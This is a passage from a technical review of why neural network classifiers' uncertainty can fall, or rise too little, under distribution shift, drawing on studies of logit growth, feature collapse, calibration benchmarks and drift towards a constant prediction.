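Later experiments support the view that the loss is responsible. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) compared two losses in predictive coding networks, which learn by a different procedure from most deep networks. The average logit norm over ten runs was 11.52 with cross-entropy, the usual loss, and 0.78 with squared error, which has its minimum at a finite target. *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* (2026) describes another way to keep the scale finite. Its classifier answers in several steps and is penalized for confident mistakes at early steps, when the answer is still ambiguous. An ordinary network that already classifies every training example correctly has no such mistakes to limit the size of its logits.

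A network's confidence can get so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) describes networks whose logits grow until rounding errors make the softmax inaccurate. In the common 32-bit format, adding exp(−17) to 1 gives exactly 1. A two-class network whose larger logit leads by 17 therefore computes a confidence of exactly 1, so it records no uncertainty.

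Growing logits can drive a model's estimate of label noise to zero even where the labels are noisy. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied linear classifiers with at least as many effective parameters as training examples. A flat boundary can then fit every training label, including those that were unlikely given their inputs. Training drives the weights to infinity and each prediction towards 0 or 1, although the true probabilities lie in between. Wu and colleagues proved that the average squared difference between predicted and true probabilities stays above a positive constant. If training stops at the right time, the predictions instead approach the true probabilities as the amount of data grows, but the proof chooses that time using the true parameters, which are unknown in practice.

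Overconfidence doesn't show on the training data, where all the confident predictions are right. Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, trained small networks on CIFAR-10 with several optimisers, the procedures that update the weights. Networks trained with an optimiser called Muon scored the correct class unusually far above the others on the training images. Their calibration error was close to zero on those images, but they were severely overconfident on test images. *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026) shows how this happens by separating the direction of the logits from their scale. When all the logits grow by the same factor, the predictions stay the same, but the loss falls on every correct one and eventually rises on every wrong one. Under distribution shift, more of the predictions are usually wrong, so this growth eventually raises the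 loss on more of them.

Uniform growth in the logits does not by itself make a network more confident on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. Suppose a familiar input has a lead of 6 and an unfamiliar one a lead of 3. Their entropies are 0.025 and 0.275 bits. If both inputs' logits triple, the unfamiliar input's entropy drops to 0.002 bits and the familiar one's to practically zero. The unfamiliar input is still the more uncertain of the two, but a system with a fixed threshold would now treat both as certain. If the unfamiliar input starts with the larger lead, as x = 3 does in the opening example, the network is already more confident on it, and the growth raises that confidence further.

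Wei and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by fixing the norm of the logits inside the loss. For a CIFAR-10 network tested on SVHN, the false-acceptance rate fell from 50.3% to 8.0%, but for a CIFAR-100 network tested on photographs of places, it fell only from 81.1% to 80.2%. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) found that the change also flattens the network's internal features along many dimensions, so some of the improvement may have a cause other than the fixed norm.

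### Different inputs with the same features

The last layer of a network computes the logits only from a list of internal features, so two inputs with the same features get the same confidence, however different they look. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls it feature collapse when a network maps distinct inputs to identical features, and relates this to neural collapse, in which the features of all training images of a class move towards a single point late in training.

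Suppose a network for classifying tissue samples has two features, h₁ for the type of tissue and h₂ for whether the picture shows tissue. In training h₂ is always the same, so it doesn't help tell the classes apart, and the network can end up with a logit difference of 2h₁. If a photograph of a brick wall gives h₁ = 3, the network classifies it with a confidence of 0.998. The confidence is this high because the logit difference leaves out h₂, the feature that would show the picture isn't of tissue. This involves no extrapolation, since h₁ = 3 may be a common value in the training data.

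Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, formalized this as a theorem about classifiers trained on a single kind of image, such as satellite pictures or X-rays. They assume that training finds features that keep all the information about the class and as little other information as possible. Any property that identifies the kind of image is constant in the training data and independent of the class, so keeping it would add information without helping to predict the class. The best features therefore have zero mutual information with that property.

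Real training only approximates that ideal. The researchers trained a network on images of colon tissue and used its softmax confidence to detect unfamiliar inputs. The false-acceptance rate for unrelated images averaged 53.0%. It was 38.2% for handwritten digits and 96.1% for photographs of textures, but only 3.3% for chest X-rays. The network could hardly have rejected so many X-rays with no information about the kind of image. For a network trained on satellite pictures, the rate was higher for unrelated images (49.8%) than for held-out types of land (41.3%), so the network did worse on the task a person would find easier.

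The features still contain some of the information missing from the softmax confidence. When Yang and colleagues replaced confidence for the colon network with a measure of how far an input's features lie from those of the training classes, the false-acceptance rate for unrelated images fell from 53.0% to 12.5%.

*Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same group, explains why. The group examined networks with 2,048 features that they had trained on eight single-domain datasets. On six of the datasets, the features effectively varied in about as many dimensions as there were classes. The last layer's output depends almost entirely on those dimensions. Unfamiliar images usually differed more from the training data in the remaining dimensions, but those differences barely affect the logits. If an unfamiliar image also looks ordinary in the dimensions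 that the last layer uses, the network's confidence must be close to its confidence on a familiar image.

The other two datasets, of rocks and of household waste, varied too much within each class to collapse in this way. If collapse were the main reason for misplaced confidence, softmax should work better on them. In the 2025 experiments, it did work better on the waste images, falsely accepting 42.0% of unrelated images. But it falsely accepted 71.8% with the rock dataset, more than with the badly collapsed colon and satellite networks. Rocks were hard to classify even among the known classes, and when a network has low confidence on familiar images, a threshold that accepts 95% of them has to be low. Still, the result suggests that collapse may not be the whole explanation.

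Feature collapse also has a different effect from the one in the ReLU theorem. If an input's features match those of training examples, its uncertainty will match theirs too. Its total uncertainty therefore falls below the training average only if its features resemble those of clear examples of a class rather than ambiguous ones.

### Features that become too strong

Shift can also push a feature beyond its usual range. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling every pixel value doubles every feature and every logit. Brightening a picture therefore raises the network's confidence, although the brightness carries no information about the class. The multiplied noise images of Hein and colleagues are an extreme case.

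There is less direct evidence that overly strong features cause this rise in confidence with ordinary images. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, list a method called ReAct, which caps internal activations to reduce overconfidence. ReAct should help if overly strong features are the cause, but Yang and colleagues found in *Domain Feature Collapse* that it helped on only some datasets. Adding ReAct to a score that combines all the logits lowered the false-acceptance rate for unrelated images from 79.2% to 48.0% for a network trained on kidney tissue, but raised it from 62.9% to 71.1% for one trained on food photographs. Averaged over ten datasets, the rate rose from 41.4% to 47.7%.

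Unfamiliar images can also produce weaker features than familiar ones. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* describes a CIFAR-10 network with only two features, so each image can be plotted as a point, and reports that the SVHN images gathered near the origin, closer to it than the CIFAR-10 images did. Weak features tend to give small differences between the logits, which mean low confidence.

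## Does uncertainty fall in experiments, or only rise too little?

Under shift, a network's uncertainty can fall, rise by too little, or rise enough to match its errors. Suppose a two-class classifier is right 90% of the time on familiar inputs, with a confidence of 0.9 on each one. Under shift, its accuracy drops to 60%. The table gives three possible confidences on the shifted inputs.

| Confidence under shift | Entropy (bits; 0.469 before) | Confidence minus accuracy | Outcome |
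|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.286 | 0.35 | uncertainty falls |
| 0.80 | 0.722 | 0.20 | uncertainty rises too little |
| 0.60 | 0.971 | 0 | uncertainty rises adequately |

Many studies report only the calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. In the example, this error starts at zero and grows whether confidence rises to 0.95 or drops to 0.80, so a growing calibration error doesn't prove that uncertainty fell. To show a fall, a study has to report entropy or confidence on both familiar and shifted data.

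An average can also hide opposite changes in individual inputs. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) proposes measuring the change in entropy between each input and its corrupted copy. That works for blur or noise, but a picture of an unknown object has no familiar original to compare it with. Most experiments compare averages or whole distributions instead.

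### Students on a new course

In *Explainability through uncertainty*, Thuy and Benoit (2024) report the clearest fall in uncertainty. They trained small networks to predict from online activity and demographic data whether a student would earn a course certificate. The training data covered 2,000 students who took an MIT introduction to programming in autumn 2012. The three test sets came from that autumn course, its spring 2013 edition, and a Harvard course on the ancient Greek hero.

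They compared a standard network with an ensemble of ten and with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout, which switches off random units at prediction time and averages the results of many passes, here 128. Accuracy fell for all of them:

| | Same course | Next edition | Greek hero course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 88.2% | 63.9% | 27.9% |
| MC dropout | 87.8% | 84.4% | 45.1% |
| Ensemble of ten | 88.5% | 84.9% | 31.0% |

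The standard network's average total uncertainty fell at each step. As in any single network, the whole fall was in the aleatoric term. On the Greek hero course, the network's uncertainty was lower than before, but its accuracy was 27.9%. A model would get the same accuracy by predicting the smaller class for everyone, because 28% of the students belonged to that class.

With MC dropout and the ensemble, the aleatoric term stayed level on the next edition of the programming course and fell substantially on the Greek hero course. The epistemic term grew by more than the aleatoric term fell, so total uncertainty rose. The four-model example shows the same pattern, in which the individual models become more certain but their disagreement raises the total.

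Thuy and Benoit show histograms with their means but give no entropy figures, so the size of these changes is unclear. The result for the next edition is also hard to interpret. The ensemble's ten members were built in the same way as the standard network, so one would expect its aleatoric term to fall when the standard network's did. On the Greek hero course it fell, as expected.

The study covers one training course and one kind of small network. The researchers deliberately chose an extreme shift, from programming to Greek literature. The experiment shows that average total uncertainty can fall while accuracy collapses, but not how often this happens.

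### Falls in other tabular data

Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, measured all three terms on three classification datasets. Adult contains census records for predicting whether someone earns over $50,000 a year, Breast Cancer contains tumour measurements, and Phoneme contains recorded vowels. To create a shift, the researchers took the two most influential numerical features and removed from the training data every case in the top or bottom 2.5% on either of them. These cases made up about half of the test set.

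| Average entropy | Single network | Ensemble of ten | Ensemble's change in AU | Ensemble's change in EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.266 → 0.231 | 0.291 → 0.253 | −0.042 | +0.004 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.027 → 0.018 | 0.033 → 0.023 | −0.012 | +0.002 |
| Phoneme | 0.310 → 0.330 | 0.323 → 0.351 | +0.018 | +0.010 |

On Adult, total uncertainty fell by 13% for both the single network and the ensemble. The ensemble's epistemic term rose, but only a tenth as much as its aleatoric term fell. Total uncertainty also fell on both Adult and Breast Cancer for MC dropout and for BatchEnsemble, an ensemble that uses fewer resources by sharing most weights among its members. Using several models therefore doesn't guarantee that total uncertainty will rise.

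These falls in uncertainty may have been correct, however, because Blørstad and colleagues report that predictive performance did not change under the shift. Someone with an extreme value on an influential feature may be easier to classify. The Adult and Breast Cancer results show that uncertainty can fall under shift, but they don't show it falling as predictions become less reliable.

In the same study, uncertainty rose under shift in a network that predicts numbers instead of classes, but the rise seems far too small. For Californian house prices, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the single network's predicted variance rose from 0.011 to 0.044. Its root-mean-square error rose from about 0.1 to 0.54, or a mean squared error of about 0.29. A correct variance would match the mean squared error on average, so 0.044 is much too low. The ensemble's predicted variance was too high, at 0.417 compared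 with a mean squared error of only about 0.03. However, a few extreme inputs can dominate such averages, and the single network had the best calibration of all the methods when the researchers checked how often its prediction intervals contained the true price.

Hoblos, Dridi and colleagues (2026), in *Dirichlet-Based Monte Carlo Dropout for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks*, found falls that did accompany lower accuracy. They tested two kinds of evidential network, DEC and IAD, on predicting who survived the sinking of the Titanic. An evidential network is a single network that outputs an amount of evidence for each class instead of a logit. Its uncertainty is

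u = K / S

where K is the number of classes and S is the total evidence plus K. With no evidence at all, u is 1, and it approaches 0 as evidence accumulates. The researchers added noise to the passengers' data, and then gave the networks records from an unrelated dataset on forest fires.

| | Accuracy: test → noisy | Median u: test | Median u: noisy | Median u: forest fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
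| DEC | 80.4% → 65.7% | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.0033 |
| IAD | 76.9% → 72.0% | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.012 |
| Dropout method | 77.6% → 62.9% | 0.026 | 0.028 | 2.0 |

Both evidential networks became more confident on the noisy data as their accuracy fell. The change was extreme on the forest fires, where DEC's u fell from 0.57 to 0.0033, which corresponds to a rise from about 1.5 units of evidence to about 600. Evidence in such a network can grow without limit, as logits can, so unusually large input values may be the reason.

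Total uncertainty did not necessarily fall along with u. If a network assigns 300 units of evidence to each of two classes, u is 0.003, but the class probabilities are equal and their entropy is 1 bit. Hoblos and colleagues report medians of u but no entropies, so their result shows misplaced certainty about the probabilities, but not necessarily about the class.

The last row is the researchers' own method. It runs a network many times with dropout and estimates S from the mean m and variance v of the probabilities for the predicted class:

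S = m(1 − m) / v − 1

It then uses the absolute value of S in the formula for u. On the noisy data, u rose only from 0.026 to 0.028 while accuracy fell by almost 15 percentage points. The value of 2.0 for forest fires could mean either high uncertainty or complete certainty, because with two classes u is 2 whenever S is 1 or −1. S is 1 if the passes disagree strongly. It is −1 if every pass gives a probability of exactly 1 and the program adds a small constant to v to avoid dividing by zero.

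### Unseen industrial parts

A single network's uncertainty can also rise but remain far too low. Thuy and Benoit trained image classifiers on five industrial parts and then tested them on ten others, for which every prediction is necessarily wrong. On the known parts, a single network was right 97.7% of the time and an ensemble of eight was right 98.5% of the time.

The researchers plotted the distribution of each uncertainty term over the test images. The single network's uncertainty was all aleatoric and only slightly higher on unseen parts than on known ones, with its most common value still around zero. The distribution of the ensemble's total uncertainty on unseen parts peaked at about 0.95 bits, with a substantial epistemic term. That is a clear rise, but well below the 2.32 bits of an even split over five classes.

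In two kinds of ensemble that need less compute, total uncertainty peaked at about 0.75 and 0.85 bits, but most of it was aleatoric. The individual members' predictions were less certain on unseen parts, so total uncertainty can be high on unfamiliar inputs without much disagreement between members.

### Rejection by threshold

With rejection by threshold, the system sends a person every input whose total uncertainty exceeds a fixed value. Lowering the threshold rejects more inputs but raises the accuracy of the accepted predictions, as long as wrong predictions tend to be more uncertain than right ones.

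Thuy and Benoit tested this on a pool of 1,500 images of known parts and 3,000 of unseen parts. If the system accepts everything, its accuracy is about 33%, because two thirds of the images have no correct answer. At low thresholds, accuracy on the accepted images reached 45% with the single network and 65% with the ensemble. Both rarely made mistakes on known parts, so nearly all the remaining errors must have been unseen parts, which made up about 55 of every 100 accepted images with the single network and 35 with the ensemble. The ensemble did much better, but a system that misidentifies a third of the parts it accepts would still be unusable on a sorting line.

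These percentages depend on the mix of images. In a factory where only one image in a hundred shows an unseen part, accuracy would be far higher for both methods.

In the student study, Thuy and Benoit rejected a chosen share of the students, starting with those whose predictions were most uncertain, instead of setting a fixed threshold. On the next edition of the programming course, all three methods could reach 100% accuracy this way, including the standard network, even though its average uncertainty had fallen. Rejecting a share depends only on how the uncertainties are ranked, and the ranking can stay the same when their level drops. Suppose correct predictions have an uncertainty of 0.3 bits and wrong ones 0.6 on the old data, and these fall to 0.1 and 0.4 on the new data. Rejecting the most uncertain predictions still removes the errors first, but a threshold of 0.5 bits chosen on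 the old data now removes none of them.

Ranking students by uncertainty also failed on the Greek hero course. The standard network gave many students an uncertainty of exactly zero, perhaps because of the rounding that occurs when one logit is far ahead of the other. The system could only reject these students at random, and accuracy stayed near 28% however many it rejected. With the ensemble, accuracy reached 95%, but only after the system had rejected 95% of the students. The researchers also measured how often the system made the right decision, which meant accepting a correct prediction or rejecting a wrong one. The ensemble did best when it rejected 80% of the students, which made 80% of its decisions right, compared with 69% if it had rejected everyone.

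*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) reports a similar decline for images, using corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures and tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. As the shift grew, accuracy on the accepted images fell further below what a perfect ordering of the images would have achieved.

### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, made the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under shift. They tested single networks, temperature scaling, MC dropout, ensembles of ten networks, and several approximate Bayesian methods on images, text, online advertising and bacterial DNA. For MNIST, they rotated the digits or moved them sideways. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five intensities each, which gave 80 shifted versions of each test set. They also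 tested on data containing none of the training classes, such as letters for the digit classifiers and house numbers for CIFAR-10.

On MNIST, every method became less accurate as the digits were rotated further from upright. Most methods had very low entropy on the letters, so they made confident predictions about images that contained no digit. Their entropy probably had not fallen, because it is already close to zero on ordinary digits. The main exception was stochastic variational inference, which learns a probability distribution for each weight. It had higher entropy on the letters but was less accurate on ordinary digits.

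For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the researchers computed the calibration error on each corrupted version of the test set. The table gives the median and 75th percentile of these errors.

| Calibration error | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
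| MC dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the corruption grew stronger. Snoek and Nado (2020), two of the benchmark's researchers, concluded in a blog post about it, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, that the models were becoming "confidently wrong" rather than less sure. The calibration errors alone don't establish this, because they would also grow if confidence fell more slowly than accuracy.

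The text experiment gives more direct evidence because its results include whole distributions of entropy. The researchers trained classifiers on ten newsgroup topics and tested them on ten other topics and on unrelated sentences. For most methods, entropy was highest on the unrelated sentences, lower on the other topics, and lowest on the training topics. Uncertainty usually rose, but only the ensembles had consistently higher entropy on the other topics.

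In the DNA experiment, many confident predictions were still wrong after such a rise. The researchers mixed ten known classes of bacteria with 60 unknown ones and kept only the predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9. Even for the best method, an ensemble, fewer than 65% of these predictions were correct.

### Why temperature scaling fails under shift

Temperature scaling calibrated the networks well on ordinary test images, but their calibration error grew significantly as the corruption increased. The method uses one temperature, fitted to familiar data, for every input.

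Suppose a network with two classes has a logit lead of 4 on familiar inputs, where its accuracy is 88%, and a lead of 3 on shifted inputs, where its accuracy is 60%. Its confidences are 0.982 and 0.953. A temperature of 2 halves both leads and lowers the confidences to 0.881 and 0.818. Confidence now matches accuracy on familiar inputs, but on shifted inputs it is still almost 22 percentage points too high, down from 35.

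The image results follow this pattern. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, temperature scaling had a lower median error than the unscaled network but a higher one than MC dropout or the ensemble. Snoek and Nado write that scaling often made things worse on shifted data. The advertising results support this, since scaling raised the median calibration error from 0.097 to 0.113, but the medians for the corrupted images don't.

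### Large pretrained classifiers

Each network in the 2019 benchmark learned from a single dataset, but many classifiers now start from a model already trained on a very large collection of images. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, such as new hospitals, scanners and countries. Classifiers built on large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch, and ensembling improved calibration further. Methods that improved calibration under shift often made it worse on familiar data.

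Pretraining does not always prevent severe overconfidence. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image encoders, most of them pretrained, on satellite and aerial photographs. An encoder turns an image into a list of features. The researchers kept each encoder's weights fixed and trained only a final layer on clean images. They then added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images. Mean accuracy fell from 0.84 on clean images to 0.34 at the third of five cloud levels and 0.15 at the fifth. Almost every model became more overconfident as the corruption increased.

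The study reports the gap between confidence and accuracy but does not report entropy. The published averages still limit what mean confidence could have been, because the calibration error is at least as large as the difference between mean confidence and accuracy. Mean confidence must have been at least 0.80 on clean images and at most about 0.71 at the third cloud level. Confidence therefore fell on average, but by much less than accuracy. If confidence is a fair guide to entropy here, uncertainty typically rose, but by far too little.

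Mean confidence may have risen in one of the 16 models, a baseline that uses random features instead of a pretrained network. On clean images its accuracy was 0.739 and its calibration error 0.039, so its mean confidence was at most 0.78. At the highest cloud level its calibration error was 0.82, which is hard to reach unless mean confidence is above 0.8. Average uncertainty over many models can therefore rise even if uncertainty falls for one of them.

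Temperature scaling did not improve calibration for the encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images, whose mean calibration error at the third cloud level was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. Ensembles of five final layers improved calibration somewhat at that level, but made it worse for one encoder at the fifth. The members of each ensemble shared a fixed encoder, so the ensembles could capture uncertainty only about the final layer. As the corruption increased, the gain in accuracy from rejecting the least confident 10% of predictions shrank to zero.

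Some large classifiers are underconfident on familiar images. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found this on ImageNet in three recent image classifiers (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA), which it compared with three older ones (ResNet, ViT and Swin). ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time, but its calibration error of 0.094 implies a mean confidence of about 77%. On a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, calibration error fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the recent models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones.

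The recent models' calibration improved under shift because they were underconfident on familiar data, not because their uncertainty responded fully to the shift. In every model, confidence generally rose relative to accuracy, which brought the recent models' confidence closer to their accuracy. For example, if accuracy drops from 86% to 76% while confidence drops from 77% to 72%, the gap shrinks from 9 percentage points to 4, even though confidence fell only half as far as accuracy.

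Temperature scaling removes that offset. An underconfident model needs a temperature below 1, which makes its predictions sharper on every input. At the highest level of image corruption, temperature scaling raised EVA's calibration error by 0.034. On corrupted photographs of skin lesions, calibration got worse as accuracy fell, as it usually does, for all the models that Hekler and colleagues tested, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They attribute the good results on ImageNet to extensive pretraining on similar images rather than to the networks' design.

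*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) describes conditions under which uncertainty would rise by an adequate amount. It studies large models pretrained to make predictions from tables of data. Under its assumptions, such a model gives the same prediction for every input far from the familiar data. Suppose the model's confidence and accuracy are both 90% on familiar inputs, and its fixed prediction for distant inputs has a confidence of 60%. If 60% of the distant inputs belong to the predicted class, confidence and accuracy are both 30 percentage points lower on those inputs. In a mixture where one input in five is distant, both averages fall by 6 points. In the ReLU theorem, by contrast, confidence tends to 1 far from the data. The rise in uncertainty is adequate only if the fixed prediction has the right confidence, which nobody can check without labels for the distant inputs.

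## Why does a single network often become less confident on unfamiliar inputs anyway?

A single network's total uncertainty is its own estimate of label noise. Nothing in the usual loss makes that estimate rise on unfamiliar inputs, but it often does. Researchers measure how useful this rise is with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing scores 50% and perfect separation scores 100%. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) reports that softmax confidence scored 75% to 99% in earlier studies, and that methods designed to capture epistemic uncertainty typically added only 1 to 5 percentage points. The paper attributes softmax confidence's performance to ordinary training, which arranges the classes helpfully in the last layer, and to the earlier layers,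 which respond weakly to inputs without the features they have learned.

### How the last layer arranges the classes

The last layer has a weight vector wₖ for each class and multiplies it by the feature vector z from the earlier layers. Leaving out the bias, a constant added to each logit, the logit is

wₖ · z = ‖wₖ‖ ‖z‖ cos θₖ

where ‖z‖ is the length of the feature vector and θₖ is its angle to the class's weight vector. A class gets a large logit when the features are strong and point in its direction.

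Pearce and colleagues worked out which arrangement of weight vectors and features minimises the usual loss plus a penalty on large weights, assuming equally common classes whose features form clusters at the same distance from the origin. For K classes, the weight vectors have equal lengths and are evenly spread, with a cosine of −1/(K−1) between any two (120 degrees apart for three classes). Each class's features cluster tightly in the direction of its weight vector. Trained networks came fairly close to this, although the weight vectors for related classes, such as dog breeds, pointed in somewhat similar directions. The same geometry appears in neural collapse, and *MahaVar* (2026) notes that researchers see patterns of neural collapse in many architectures even before collapse is complete.

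With this arrangement, familiar inputs occupy a few tight clusters far from the boundaries between classes. Most of the space near those boundaries is empty, and any input that lands there has a higher entropy than nearly all familiar ones. To test whether the arrangement matters, Pearce and colleagues trained small networks on three MNIST digits with the last layer's weights fixed in different positions. They used pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs. Test accuracy was about 99.5% for every arrangement, but the AUROC was high only when the weights were evenly spread or free to train.

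Later results conflict on whether even tighter clusters would help. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that compact, well-separated features generally improve detection. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) found that detection got worse with CenterLoss, an extra training term that pulls each class's features together. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) attributes failures to detect images with simple geometric structure to neural collapse. The last two papers propose detectors that use the features directly, so their results are only indirect evidence about softmax confidence.

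### Weak responses to missing features

Even when the clusters are evenly arranged, an unfamiliar input can land inside a cluster or beyond it. According to Pearce and colleagues, a deep network makes this less likely by acting as a filter. A convolutional unit responds most strongly when a patch matches the pattern of its weights, and training shapes the later layers to match whatever distinguishes the classes. In a network trained on digits, a picture of a shirt matches few of these patterns, and rarely in the combinations that a digit produces. Its feature vector therefore tends to be short and to point between the classes.

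They summarise both effects in a simplified formula. With weight vectors of length 1 and θ as the angle to the nearest one,

confidence = 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−‖z‖ (1/(K − 1) + cos θ)))

For ten classes, it gives these values:

| Feature strength ‖z‖ | Match cos θ | Confidence | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.904 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.561 | 2.38 |
| 0 | any | 0.100 | 3.32 |

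Halving the feature strength has the same effect as a temperature of 2, but only on the inputs with weak features.

In networks trained on five image datasets, both quantities tended to be lower for unfamiliar images. Pearce and colleagues also ran a broader test, in which they trained a network on MNIST digits shrunk to 9 × 9 black-and-white pixels and then gave it more than 100 million random pixel patterns. The patterns with the highest confidence for each digit were noisy but resembled that digit. This supports the filter account, although the result covers only the most confident patterns, not the network's typical confidence on the rest.

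Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, similarly propose that detectors based on logits respond to the absence of familiar features, not to the presence of something new. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, add that small weights in the last layer suppress features that could help distinguish known classes from unknown ones. Their detector combines the features from before and after this suppression, and both contributed to its performance. The basic pattern also appears in CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and text. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that in CLIP, unfamiliar images have a lower top logit than ImageNet images and higher logits for the other classes, both of which lower confidence.

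### Where the effect fails

Pearce and colleagues trained networks on each of five datasets, used the other four as unfamiliar inputs, and estimated what kept the AUROC of entropy below 100%. They compared entropy with a score that measures how rare an input's features are among the training data, and attributed any gain from this score to the softmax. This part of the shortfall includes both unfamiliar inputs with very high confidence and familiar inputs that are ambiguous. They attributed the rest to overlap, where familiar and unfamiliar inputs have the same features.

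| Trained on | AUROC of entropy | Points lost to softmax | Points lost to overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 88.7% | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 90.9% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 88.4% | 4.2 | 7.4 |

Overlap does more harm on average, but not for the two simplest datasets. The method may also overstate the effect of overlap, because it counts any flaw in the comparison score as overlap. In one clear case of overlap, a network trained on three kinds of clothing, including ankle boots, consistently classified handwritten digits as ankle boots with high confidence.

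A pretrained network did much better, with a mean AUROC of 99.5% for entropy. Pretraining may not fully explain the improvement, because this network's five tasks, which included satellite pictures, pets and flowers, look very different from one another.

### Drift towards a constant prediction

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur et al., 2023) proposes that as inputs become less familiar, a network's predictions drift towards the optimal constant solution, the single prediction that would minimise average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier trained with the usual loss, this is the frequency of each class in the training data. With ten equally common classes, predictions therefore drift towards 10% for each class, which gives an entropy of 3.32 bits.

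They tested this on eight datasets of images and text, with shifts such as added noise, sketches in place of photographs, and new subtypes of known classes. To measure the size of each shift, they trained a separate classifier to tell the shifted data from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the network's predictions were to the constant. The result for Amazon reviews is probably exaggerated, because they kept only the shifted reviews that the network had misclassified, and wrong predictions tend to be less confident anyway.

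The drift also appeared in networks that predict both a number and its variance. Their predicted variance rose under shift, so the effect isn't just a general shrinking of outputs.

Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and adds a bias. Kang and colleagues found that features of training inputs lie mostly in directions the weights respond to, while features of shifted inputs lie more outside those directions. The signal from a shifted input therefore weakens from layer to layer, until the biases largely determine the output. When they set the signal to zero in a late layer, the biases alone produced a prediction close to the optimal constant solution, which is the best prediction that ignores the input. They saw the signal weaken for rotated digits, noisy CIFAR-10 images, and sketches of ImageNet classes. In the digit and CIFAR-10 networks, this happened with batch normalisation,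 layer normalisation and neither. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), the detection method NeCo relies on a related observation that unfamiliar features are nearly perpendicular to the directions in which familiar features vary.

Kang and colleagues' theorem covers a simpler case, with two classes, inputs of limited size, and deep, wide ReLU networks without biases. Training then produces weight matrices that each respond to little more than one direction. If the features of an unfamiliar input have almost no component along that direction in even one layer, the final output is small. Kang and colleagues expect this to happen because training never adjusts the network on such inputs, but the theorem does not prove it. For a network with one bias, in the last layer, they proved that the training examples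 closest to the decision boundary determine that bias. It therefore matches the overall class frequencies only if those examples have a similar mix of classes.

*When to Trust a PFN* gives another argument for why predictions become constant far from familiar examples. Its proof covers models that compare each new input with those examples. It assumes that the model weights all the examples about equally when the input is far enough away, so the resulting features are an average that no longer depends on the input.

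Drift towards the class frequencies produces high entropy only if the classes are reasonably balanced. If 99% of the training examples belong to one class, the constant prediction is (0.99, 0.01), which has an entropy of 0.081 bits. A network that drifted all the way to this prediction would assign every unfamiliar input to the common class with 99% confidence.

Kang and colleagues also report two exceptions. Adversarial digits produced stronger features than ordinary ones and moved the predictions away from the constant. In a network that estimates age from photographs of faces, blur had the expected effect, but speckled noise strengthened the features and raised the estimated age. The researchers suspect the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

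### How confidence can both rise and fall

In the ReLU theorem, confidence tends to 1 as an input grows larger and larger and moves far from the data. Most of these experiments instead change what an image shows and keep its pixel values within the normal range, so their results don't necessarily contradict the theorem.

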